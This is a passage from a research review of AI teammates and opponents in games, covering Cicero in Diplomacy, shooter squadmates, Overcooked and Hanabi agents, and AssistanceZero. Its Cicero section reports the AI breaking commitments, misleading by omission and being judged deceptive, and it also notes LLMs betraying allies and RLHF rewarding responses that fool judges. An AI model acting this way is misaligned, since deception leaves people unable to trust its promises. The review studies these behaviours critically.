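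Second, they ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. This time the researchers told people in advance that they would face an AI. Before each round of negotiation, people entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie.

The researchers trained a program to extract proposed moves from messages. They then applied two definitions:

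- A player *breaks a commitment* by agreeing to an action that does not appear in their final orders.
- A player *persuades* another by suggesting an action that was not in the other's original plan but does appear in their final orders.

Suppose England asks Germany to move a fleet to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany had planned to move to the North Sea but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany attacks Norway instead, Germany has broken a commitment.

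| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero, but the evidence about deception is weak. Only about half of the broken commitments the program reported were real, and it missed nearly a third of those experts found. It also can't detect a false promise of alliance that mentions no particular move. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player as people did, which lowers its rate of broken commitments per message. The program found 1.3 broken commitments per player per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

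The program was more accurate about persuasion. People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. This may be partly because Cicero chooses its proposals from actions it already considers likely. Proposing something the recipient had planned anyway can help two players coordinate, but it doesn't count as persuasion.

People marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. This suggests that they distrusted Cicero more, but it isn't reliable evidence of who was lying, since people correctly identified only five of the lies that other people told them. People also lied to Cicero more, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it and 2 per cent of those to each other. Of 42 survey responses, 45 per cent agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17 per cent agreed that the AI players did.

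The study also reports that people could reliably identify Cicero. It used an F-score, which combines the share of players labelled as AI who really were AI with the share of AI players who received that label. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, where 1 is a perfect score. But someone who labelled every opponent as AI would have scored about 0.8, because about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. Players who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, which is stronger evidence that people could learn to recognise it.

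A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. A comparison by country is clearer. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries, although the difference was small for Italy.

### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, concludes that Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest failed. It says that Cicero made a commitment in one game that it never intended to keep, and attacked Russia in another despite an agreement. Cicero also mentioned a girlfriend to a human player, which may have made it seem more like a trustworthy person.

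Cicero's design helps explain how both descriptions could be partly true. Its messages about the current turn are based on the orders it plans at that moment, so many of its promises are sincere in that limited sense. But it replans after every message, and nothing requires it to warn a player when its new plan breaks a promise. Its messages about later turns are tied even less closely to its plans, because the intended orders for those turns come from a model that imitates people. A promise about next year may therefore resemble what a person would say without reflecting any plan of Cicero's.

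Cicero can also mislead people by omission. One filter rejects messages that would lower its expected score, such as one telling a neighbour about a coming attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it leads other players to accept, whatever its designers intended. The paper attributes the deception to Cicero pursuing goals through dialogue in a game where revealing hostile plans puts a player at a disadvantage.

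If the measured rates are roughly right, few of Cicero's messages about moves led to a broken commitment, so they can fairly be called "largely honest". But that description is a poor guide to how far an ally could rely on Cicero. Someone who leaves a border undefended because of a promise loses just as much whether Cicero lied or meant the promise and later changed its plan. Cicero's designers also acknowledged that it did not consider how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game, a concern that gives many people a reason to keep their word.

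Human Diplomacy players also break promises, and they accept betrayal as part of the game. An agent can therefore follow their conventions closely and still be an untrustworthy partner outside the game.

### Language models in Diplomacy since Cicero

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later used Cicero to help people play by suggesting moves and messages based on what a player intended to do. In a dozen games, the advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes outperform them. Reading the advice could help even players who didn't follow it, perhaps because it showed them what others might be planning.

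People have difficulty spotting lies, so *Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents a system that looks for deceptive proposals and prompts players to reconsider before they finalise their orders. The paper uses games played by people and Cicero, and compares the system with a language model that judges the messages directly.

Other researchers have tested general-purpose language models, which lack Cicero's special training. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 gave fewer successful orders of various kinds and ended with far fewer supply centres when the models could negotiate than when they couldn't. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. Another model rated nearly all of the 1,864 messages it checked as consistent with the sender's stated objectives, so open inconsistency doesn't seem to explain o1's decline. The study found that most of the models lacked the flexibility of skilled human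 negotiators.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that models tended to make promises they could easily keep. They betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than other players, which makes sense because neighbours are the most useful early allies and the most likely later rivals. Some models were consistently aggressive and others more diplomatic, so a person would have to learn what to expect from each one. The study did not include games with human opponents, and the models it and *SPIN-Bench* tested are now more than a year old.

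*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares human and model messages by the tactics they use, such as discussing plans for a move. This comparison can show whether a model negotiates as people do, but not whether people would accept its offers or keep their deals with it.

Further training may also change how models negotiate. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for such changes in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its hypotheses include agents increasingly offering specific concessions in return for specific commitments and proposing more formal non-aggression pacts. Such offers would be easier for a stranger to understand than a private code, but a human ally would still need to find out whether the agent keeps its promises.

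## AI teammates in shooters, from Quake III to PUBG

Cicero's opponents had five minutes per turn to work out its plans. In a shooter, players fight in real time, usually seeing through their character's eyes, and often have less than a second to work out what a teammate is planning. Teammates win or lose together, so speed is a bigger problem than trust.

### Capture the Flag with agents and people

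Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play a version of the shooter Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams each try to take the flag from the other's base and bring it home, and players can tag opponents to put them briefly out of play. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the screen image and the game points, learned without recordings of human play, and could not talk to each other.

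A match involves thousands of actions but has only one result, so winning alone is too rare a signal to learn from. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward, *w*(ρ), where ρ stands for the game points it has just seen and *w* is its own way of valuing them. One agent might value capturing a flag far more than tagging an opponent, while another values them about equally. Training works on two levels:

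1. During matches, each agent learns to earn as much internal reward as it can.
2. Over many matches, the program estimates how good each agent is at winning. It replaces weak agents with slightly altered copies of better ones, including altered versions of *w*.

Ways of valuing events that don't help the team win therefore tend to die out.

The researchers trained 30 agents at once. In each match, an agent played with and against others in the group of similar skill on a newly generated map, so it couldn't rely on one partner's habits or one map's layout. Overcooked researchers later varied both partners and kitchens for the same reason. But all the partners in the Quake III training were agents learning in the same way, so the agents got no experience of how people play.

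The researchers then held a tournament on new maps, in which agents, scripted bots and people with experience of such games played as teammates and opponents. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. A person had a chance of beating two agents only with an agent as a partner, and that chance was just 5 per cent. In a separate test, two professional games testers who could talk freely won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6 per cent, even after practising for 12 hours against the same pair of agents.

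The 5 per cent win rate is weak evidence that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never seen, though Jaderberg and colleagues take it as a sign that they could. Two equally good pairs of agents would each win about half their games, so replacing one agent with a person cut the pair's chances from about 50 per cent to 5. The person may have been the weaker player, or the two may have coordinated badly. To find out which, the researchers could have replaced the person with an agent of about the same skill that had trained with the others.

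Carroll and colleagues' objection that a team can win through an agent's individual skill also partly applies here. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds and succeeded in 80 per cent of their attempts to tag, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48 per cent for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people, so good aim explains only part of their success.

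DeepMind also surveyed the participants, who rated the agents as more collaborative than human players. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, by contrast, people disliked the learned agent. But DeepMind's participants may have called its agents collaborative because the agents were good at winning, and DeepMind did not test whether players could tell what an agent intended to do next.

The researchers found that one unit in an agent's neural network was active only when its teammate held the flag. This shows that the agent tracked what its teammate was doing, but not that the teammate could follow the agent's plans. At one stage of training, agents followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, which a person would probably find easy to understand. They had stopped doing this by the end of training, presumably because it no longer helped them win.

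### Turning a spoken order into an action

The people in DeepMind's tournament couldn't tell the agents what to do. Many commercial shooters let players give orders through hotkeys or a command wheel, but these offer only general commands such as "attack" or "retreat". A player can't use them to say which building to search. At Tencent, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *F.A.C.U.L*, built a squadmate for the game Arena Breakout: Infinite that takes spoken orders. Suppose a player says, "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot". The system works as follows:

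1. A speech recogniser turns the order into text.
2. A small language model splits the text into parts and finds the action and the object in each. Here, the agent should move to the red door, while the second part describes what the player will do.
3. The model also estimates how confident it is. If its confidence is too low, a larger language model takes over and writes a short program from ready-made actions, such as moving, attacking or opening a door.
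4. A search program compares the words "red door" with the labels of objects in the game. If it finds too few matches, it compares the words with pictures of the objects. It then ranks the candidates by their distance and direction from the player.
5. A behaviour tree, which is a branching set of rules for choosing actions, carries out the order, and the agent answers aloud.

The third step depends on the small model being uncertain about orders that fit none of its categories. The researchers trained it to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers for these orders, so that it would pass them on instead of making a confident mistake.

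The search can also follow a chain of descriptions. If a player mentions a box behind a sofa on the first floor of a motel, the program finds the floor first, then the sofa, then the box.

To test the system, players gave orders during 100 sessions and marked each response with a thumbs up or down. At least two experienced players then corrected the failures, which produced a test set of 2,550 orders.

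| Version | Orders handled correctly | Response time | Orders processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model and text search only | 73.9% | 599 ms | 2,050 |
| Larger model for every order, with picture search | 89.2% | 614 ms | 210 |
| Full system | 87.2% | 613 ms | 916 |

Combining the models hardly changes how long a player waits, but it saves computing power, which matters to a company with many players online at once. The accuracy figures may favour the full system, because whenever a player approved a response, that response became the correct answer, and another version might have been marked wrong for doing something equally sensible.

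Some orders are still too hard for the agent. It may not know what "the richest building" means, and it can't find the second window from the left on an upper floor. If a player asks for a countdown, it has to refuse because nobody has added that action to its behaviour tree.

The agent can also respond to remarks that aren't orders. For example, it brings water when a player says "I'm thirsty". It responds to what the remark implies, like the Hanabi agent that assumed people's hints had a purpose.

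In Wei and colleagues' examples, the agent often answers an order with "Copy that" or "Roger that" and sets off without saying exactly what it plans to do. If the room contains two blue boxes, the player has to watch where the agent goes to learn which one it chose. If the agent named the object and its position, the player could correct a mistake sooner.

The researchers also asked 24 players to compare the agent with random human teammates, a command wheel and playing alone. Players most enjoyed games with the agent or with random people, and thought these teammates helped them most in winning. They preferred the agent for interaction, carrying out orders, efficient collaboration and casual play. Wei and colleagues chose participants who played often and had already used the agent, so people who had tried it and given up were unlikely to take part. They recorded preferences and did not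 compare how often teams won.

### PUBG Ally

In PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS, players search a large map for weapons and fight until only one player or team is left. From 17 June to 1 July 2026, its South Korean maker, KRAFTON, ran a public test of a talking AI teammate called PUBG Ally. Each player was paired with one Ally, and TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* reports that these pairs fought other such pairs.

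Two of the developers described Ally's design to NVIDIA, which supplied some of the technology. A behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in real time. A language model with 2 billion parameters, small by current standards, interprets what the player says, writes Ally's speech and chooses how to cooperate, passing those actions to the behaviour tree. It runs when the player speaks or when something happens in the match. Both run on the player's own computer. KRAFTON had tried larger models in remote data centres, but their answers often came too late.

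The language model can't see the screen, so it calls tools that return text about part of the situation, such as its own health and ammunition, its teammate, nearby items or the current fight. KRAFTON trained it on examples from a larger model, which taught it to check the facts again instead of relying on information from earlier in the match. The developers also limited the task to one map, one mode and a fixed list of items.

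These checks can help Ally describe the present correctly, but keeping a promise is harder. If Ally says it is coming to help, that becomes true only if the behaviour tree then sends it there and no sudden attack stops it. Cicero had a related problem, because it could announce its actual plan and then change it. In Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, KRAFTON's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, said the hardest technical task was controlling speech and action together without conflict. The developers used automatic tests to check that the two agreed. Neither account reports how often they didn't, so it is hard to judge how far KRAFTON has solved the problem.

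KRAFTON studied how English, Korean and Chinese speakers talk during PUBG matches, including their slang, abbreviations and names for places on the map. Ally can therefore understand and use terms that players already know.

Ally also remembers details about players between matches. One player asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and in later matches it found the weapon without a reminder. Another told Ally their name once and heard it use the name in the next match. Players liked this feature, but it shows how Ally adapts to players it has already played with rather than how well it cooperates with new ones.

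To collect training data, KRAFTON rented whole internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play with Ally. Inven Global reports about 40,000 matches, while *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), citing the development team's own paper, reports nearly 39,000 sessions. The company kept installing new versions, so the latest data always came from people playing with a recent Ally. Unlike a fixed human proxy, these people could change how they played as the agent improved, and KRAFTON could observe those changes directly.

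The developers first tried to score each version with a weighted sum of measures of its speech and actions. As in Hanabi, the designers' idea of a good teammate did not closely match what people wanted, and testers ranked the versions very differently from how KRAFTON had predicted. The company then released several versions at a time and adjusted the weights to fit what players valued.

Players don't necessarily want the strongest partner either. Kwak Min-gu (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that in July 2026 the head of KRAFTON's game AI research said people dislike bots that play too well. The company is therefore developing Ally at several skill levels, from one that just fills an empty place to one as skilled as a person.

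### What players' approval can show

Luo and colleagues report that players' survey answers favoured recommending Ally by a margin of 25.1 points. This suggests that many people enjoyed it, but the margin doesn't measure how well they cooperated. People who volunteer to play with an AI are probably more interested in such teammates than most players, and those who dislike the experience may leave before answering questions. Novelty can also raise approval. TechRadar's writer, however, was unimpressed at the start of the test.

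The margin also lacks a comparison with ordinary bots or human partners, so Ally could be much better than a bot and still be a worse partner than most people, or the reverse. According to GamesBeat, strangers in this kind of game often wander off and leave their partners exposed. NVIDIA says some players have nobody to play with or would rather learn without pressure. An AI that just stays nearby might please these players without understanding much of what they say.

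During development, KRAFTON compared versions of Ally by giving people different ones and asking for their opinions. These tests can show which version players prefer, but not how much the language model adds, because every version used a behaviour tree to move and shoot.

The Honor of Kings trial is better evidence about what communication adds because it compared win rates with silent and communicating agents, but it was small. A company can observe far more players, including beginners, and see whether they come back without being paid.

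A shooter company could combine these advantages by assigning willing players at random to one of three partners:

- the full talking agent
- the same behaviour tree with a command wheel instead of speech
- a human stranger

Comparing the two AI partners would show what spoken language adds, and the stranger would be a realistic standard for both. The company could compare how well the teams did, how often people chose to play again and how well they predicted their partner's next move. Wei and colleagues asked players about similar alternatives but did not randomly assign players to them or measure the results. Ubisoft has also tested AI teammates with players but, according to Luo and colleagues, has not run a controlled study of the outcomes.

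### How delay limits cooperation

KRAFTON's choice of a small local model makes sense in light of an experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*. They built a simple shooter in which four characters work together to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. Copies of one language model control the characters. Each copy sees only its own character's view and can't message the others. The team gets a score between 0 and 1.

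In the turn-based version, the game waits until every agent has chosen an action. In the real-time versions, it moves on every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and any agent that hasn't chosen an action stands still. The researchers also tested a hand-written bot and a version of the task with only one character. The table gives average scores.

| Controller | Typical response time | Team of four: game waits | Team: 250 ms steps | Team: 40 ms steps | Alone: game waits | Alone: 40 ms steps |
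|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Hand-written bot | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini was by far the best team player when the game waited for its response. In real time, it did worse than two smaller models that responded faster, and the simple bot did better than all of them.

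The researchers conclude that cooperation is especially sensitive to delay, because teammates have to keep in time with each other. Only some of the models' scores support this. With 40-millisecond steps, Gemini kept 5 per cent of its score in a team and 17 per cent alone, and GPT-5.4 also lost proportionally more in a team. Gemma lost about the same proportion in both cases, and Qwen lost more when it played alone. Much of the drop in scores is therefore unrelated to having teammates.

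The rules of the test also make slow models look especially bad. Each action lasts one step, and then the character does nothing until the next answer arrives, whereas a human player can keep running while thinking. A model that needs 3.2 seconds to answer acts on about one step in 13 when steps last 250 milliseconds, and about one in 81 when they last 40 milliseconds.

More careful coordination can lengthen the delay. When one copy of Gemini controlled all four characters, the team did better in the turn-based game, but each decision took about one and a half times as long. With 40-millisecond steps, central control brought little or no benefit. Adding memory and several stages of reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini. These additions still helped a small, fast version of Qwen, though its scores stayed very low.

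These results concern language models that control every movement. F.A.C.U.L. and Ally are less affected because a behaviour tree keeps their characters moving while a language model interprets what the player said. A wait of 0.6 seconds is acceptable after an order to go to the green car, but if the player shouts a warning about an enemy, the behaviour tree has to react before the language model has processed the warning.

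Newer models can write their own fast layer. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol writes a small control program that plays between the model's decisions. The model can also prepare sequences of actions in advance. In one comparison, agents with these tools averaged 659 steps per game, compared with 77 for agents without them. The agents without the tools used up their limit of 100 model calls in every game they lost. The experiment measured how well models play, but a human teammate might find such an agent hard to follow, because the model tends to keep rewriting its program when a game goes badly.

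### An agent that can refuse an order

Splitting an agent into a fast part and a slow part creates a further problem when the player's order conflicts with what is happening in the fight. Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders* describes an agent that may refuse an order, which Jing-Wen Yang of Tencent Games presented in August 2026. The demonstration used Peacekeeper Elite, a mobile game similar to PUBG.

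The slow part is a model that reads maps and written reports of the situation. It chooses a goal, such as reaching a safe area, and a short sequence of skills to achieve it, such as walking to a car and then driving. The fast part carries out these skills. If an enemy appears on the way, the agent drops the sequence and makes a new plan.

Tencent trained the fast skills separately by reinforcement learning, without recordings of people. A fighting agent gains 1 point for eliminating its opponent and loses 0.01 per step. A driving agent gains 1 point for reaching its destination and has the same penalty per step. A retreating agent can't attack, gains 0.01 for each step it survives and loses 1 if it is eliminated. None of these rewards depends on a teammate, so any cooperation in using these skills has to come from the slow part, which decides when to use each one.

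That part treats the player's words as one more piece of information. It ignores casual chat and weighs tactical suggestions against the situation. If the agent is badly hurt and the player calls for a retreat, it stops fighting, finds cover and heals. If the player tells it to fetch a vehicle while it is shooting at a nearby enemy, it refuses and keeps fighting.

Refusing can be the cooperative choice, since the Honor of Kings agents lost games because they obeyed nearly every command. But a player who sees the agent stay where it is can't easily tell whether it has refused, misheard the order or got stuck. The player would need to respond differently in each case, so the agent would need to say briefly what it is doing and why. The agent may also be wrong to refuse. The player might want the vehicle because they have seen a second enemy team approaching, and if the agent gives its reason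 for staying, they have a chance to explain.

Yang listed matching the agent's words, intentions and actions as one of the remaining problems. They have to match so that players can understand the agent's intentions and reasoning. This is difficult because the fast part can change what the agent is doing before the slow part describes it. A teammate might announce that it is heading for the car, then turn to face an enemy and explain the change only after the fight has begun.

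## Helpers that talk or infer the player's goal

Squadmates in shooters mostly respond to what a player tells them, but researchers have also built game partners that try to work out what a person is doing or wants. Some are language models that can exchange messages with the player, and one helps people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plan.

### Messages in a busy kitchen

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether messages help people work with a language-model partner. They used a harder version of Overcooked where players make three kinds of burger, worth 15 to 25 points each. Players lose 10 points for a missed order or a wrong dish, and beef left too long in the pan starts a fire. The burgers share ingredients, so a player who sees the partner fetch bread can't tell which burger it is for.

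The agent ran on GPT-4o mini and came in two versions. One regularly reviewed the game, described the person's habits in words and suggested how to adapt to them. It might note, for example, that the person usually starts with the orders about to expire. The other version made no such inferences.

The researchers divided people into four groups according to who could send messages. People cooked using the keyboard and sent messages by clicking on any of 11 ready-made ones, such as a request for bread. The agent wrote its own messages of fewer than ten words. Each person played three games with each version, and the researchers did not tell them how the versions differed. The analysis covers 68 of the 80 participants. The table gives the average of people's best scores.

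| Who could send messages | Agent without inference | Agent with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Teams scored about 13 to 16 points less when both sides could send messages than when neither could, a difference of roughly one burger. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of communicating, but the vast majority of people sent less than one message per game on average. Those in the two-way group therefore had almost the same experience as those who could only receive messages, yet they scored about 5 points less. With 16 to 18 people per group, differences between the players may explain part of the pattern.

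Players' comments support the idea that messages were a burden. Those who could send messages said that doing so got in the way of cooking, and most of those who received them found it hard to pay attention to them. Some said the agent's messages saved them from repeating work it had already started, while others noticed that the agent didn't always do what it said.

The inferences about the person made no significant difference to scores but affected how people felt. People agreed more with "I feel the agent understands me" when they played with the version that made inferences, by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference for "I understand the agent" was about half as large.

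People judged whether the agent understood them mainly by what it did, and felt understood when it took on jobs they weren't doing. To understand the agent, some looked for regular patterns, such as whether it always did a particular task right after another. Others looked for a division of labour, such as the agent cooking beef because they were chopping lettuce. An agent that never adapts could satisfy the first group, but the second group expected it to respond to them.

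Talking may help more when players can't finish the job without sharing information. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, built a game in which a person and a language-model agent change the colours of boxes to match targets. Each starts with only one type of tool, such as an axe or a pickaxe, and neither can complete the task alone. People liked that the agents took the initiative and said what they planned to do, but wanted faster responses. These opinions don't show how much talking improved the teams' play.

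### Sharing the work between a fast part and a slow part

Like the talking squadmates, cooks controlled by language models need a way to keep moving while the model generates its output. Several designs borrow from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one.

The burger-making agent already worked roughly like this, and the same team developed the design further in DPT-Agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, describe three processes:

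1. A state machine, which is a set of predefined situations with rules for moving between them, always has a next task ready, such as preparing beef. A simple program turns the task into individual moves.
2. In the background, a language model describes the person's habits and updates written guidelines for the agent's own play.
3. The model turns its conclusions into short rules that change what the state machine does. One rule might be to put out the fire if there is one. The condition matters because the fire may already be out by the time the model responds.

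Language models that chose each task directly, without the state machine, all did worse than the state machine alone. Combining the two helped slow models most. With scripted partners, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 74 points in DPT-Agent and 21 in each of two older designs, ReAct and Reflexion. In the older designs, more reasoning means a longer wait for the next decision.

The researchers then analysed games played by 68 students, 36 in one kitchen and 32 in another. Each student played two games with each of four agents, all of which used GPT-4o mini and the state machine. Students also ranked the agents, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last.

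| Agent | First kitchen: score | First kitchen: preference | Second kitchen: score | Second kitchen: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99 | 2.4 | 115 | 2.0 |
| Reflexion | 98 | 2.2 | 120 | 2.3 |
| DPT-Agent without inference about the person | 103 | 2.5 | 152 | 3.0 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 112 | 2.8 | 161 | 2.8 |

In the second kitchen, both versions of DPT-Agent clearly beat the older designs. Inferring the person's habits added only 8 or 9 points in each kitchen, which could be due to chance. Students in the second kitchen slightly preferred the version without this feature, perhaps because that version did a little more of the work. The main results with people don't include the state machine alone, so they don't show how much a language model adds to a partner that can already cook.

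DPMT, a similar agent, gives the fast job to a small language model, which chooses the most probable of 21 ready-made tasks (Li, Ding and colleagues, *DPMT*, 2025). Meanwhile, a larger model, GPT-4o, infers what the person knows about the game, then how they like to work, and finally what they are about to do. For example, it might infer that a person knows the recipes, prefers to prepare ingredients and is about to chop a tomato.

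Thirty people played with DPMT and three other agents in three kitchens. They rated DPMT between 4.0 and 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 to 3.2 for an earlier agent called HLAgent and 2.0 to 2.2 for a version of DPMT without the inferences. DPMT also had the highest average score in every kitchen. But HLAgent was designed to take commands from its partner, and players couldn't give any in this trial.

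The version without inferences is also a poor comparison because it gets no help from the large model. In a fairer test, the researchers removed one stage of inference at a time, and scores fell in every kitchen. But the human partner in those games followed a fixed strategy, which made them easier to predict. Inference may also have helped DPMT more than DPT-Agent because a small language model needs more guidance than a state machine already programmed to cook.

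### Language models as Hanabi partners

Hanabi players take turns, so a slow partner matters less. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, each in teams of two to five copies of itself, with ten games for each team size. The best models averaged about 15 points out of 25, compared with the researchers' estimate of roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Grok 3 Mini reached 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games when the prompt gave strategic advice and listed what each hidden card could still be.

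These results are from January 2026, but the models, which also include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old. The scoring is also generous, because it counts points from games in which the team lost all its lives.

Part of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. When the models had to maintain their own notes about what each player knew, o3's average score fell by 1.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's and o4-mini's each fell by about 3.7.

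In the same setting, the researchers added one copy of Grok 3 Mini to teams of o4-mini. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of only Grok averaged 14.9. The mixed teams scored in between, so they avoided the collapse seen when self-play agents from separate runs are paired. Both models may have learned similar ideas about hints from human writing. They may also have played mostly by the literal facts, as GPT-5.4 did in the experiment by Fukushima and Puphal, which would leave few conventions that could conflict. The experiment tested only one pairing of models and included no people.

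Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies that allow a closer comparison with human partners. DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 5.4 and 14.6 points with them, depending on the number of players and whether the prompt included the H-Group conventions. The best agent trained without human games averaged 21.0 with the two-player proxies. DeepSeek-R1's scores with copies of itself also varied by test. *SPIN-Bench* reported about 6 points in two-player games, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt.

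Training can improve a weak model considerably. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on ratings of possible Hanabi moves, and its average score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini. The training also helped it at a different cooperative game, in which ten agents each propose a number and try to make the total match a hidden target. They hear only whether the total is too high or too low. The share of games won rose from 61 to 73 per cent, and the gain was similar when the researchers repeated the test.

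### Assistance games

In Hanabi and Overcooked, the agent knows from the start what earns points, but an assistant often has to find out what its user wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, study this problem as an assistance game, in which a person and a helper share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. The helper tries to maximise

*J* = the expected value of Σ γ^*t* × *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ),

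where *s* is the situation at time *t*, *a*_H and *a*_R are the actions of the person and the helper, θ is the goal, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The person can use θ when choosing an action, but the helper can use only what has happened so far. It therefore benefits from learning the goal, and from acting in ways that fit what the person is doing.

In the researchers' version of Minecraft, the person sees a transparent blueprint of a house. The helper sees the blocks already in place and the person's actions, but not the blueprint. The reward for each step is

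*d*(before, θ) − *d*(after, θ),

where *d* is the smallest number of blocks that the players still have to place or break to finish the house. A correct block therefore earns 1 point, and a block in a space that should stay empty loses 1.

Suppose the helper thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a wooden block belongs in a space and a 20 per cent chance that the space should stay empty. Placing the block has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the chance that the block belongs there is only 40 per cent, the expected reward is −0.2, so the helper would do better to work elsewhere until the person reveals more. The helper can dig the foundation with little knowledge of the plan but needs a lot more to add the final decorations.

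Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has about 10^400. A helper trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

### Combining goal prediction with search

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move, but a helper knows neither what the person will do next nor how much its own action is worth. AssistanceZero therefore works as follows:

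1. The network estimates how likely each type of block is to belong in each space.
2. It also predicts the person's next action.
3. The search tries out sequences of actions, using the second prediction for the person's moves and the first to estimate the reward.
4. The helper chooses among the actions that the search explored most.

After each set of training games, the network improves its predictions using the real blueprints and the practice partner's actual moves. It also learns to choose the actions the search favoured. Once trained, it helped just as well without the search, so the search was useful mainly during training.

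The practice partner was a model of a person. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, nine of them with an experienced human helper, and compared several models with these people. In ten minutes of building alone, people completed 80 per cent of the house. A model that only imitated them completed 41 per cent, and models trained only to score points completed 99 or 100 per cent. The researchers chose a model that completed 75 per cent. It plans ahead but favours human-like actions, much like the Diplomacy agents anchored to human play.

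With this practice partner, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's actions from about 245 to 179. A helper trained by imitation built only 3 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's actions by about 4.

### The trial with people

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained helper and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They did not know which helper was which. AssistanceZero had not trained with any of the participants or their houses.

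People rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained helper and 4.0 for the human helper. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

Participants were impressed by how the helper responded to corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks, a person could break one or two and it would remove the others. The helper thus learned something about the whole wall from a broken block, much as a Hanabi player can learn more from a hint than its literal content. The person didn't need to learn a special signal, because breaking the block was already the natural way to fix the mistake.

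The comparison with the imitation-trained helper is less informative than the ratings suggest, because that helper had only nine recorded sessions of a human helper to copy. It had first learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions, but more human examples might have made it much better.

### Could this replace training on human approval?

Developers commonly train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this method has two faults that assistance games could avoid. It can reward deception, because a response that fools its judges earns their approval. Judging one response at a time also discourages clarifying questions, because a question may look less helpful than a confident answer.

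In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so asking a question that reveals the goal can increase later rewards. The researchers suggest a version for chat in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. For coding, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the program must pass. The assistant would then have an incentive to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

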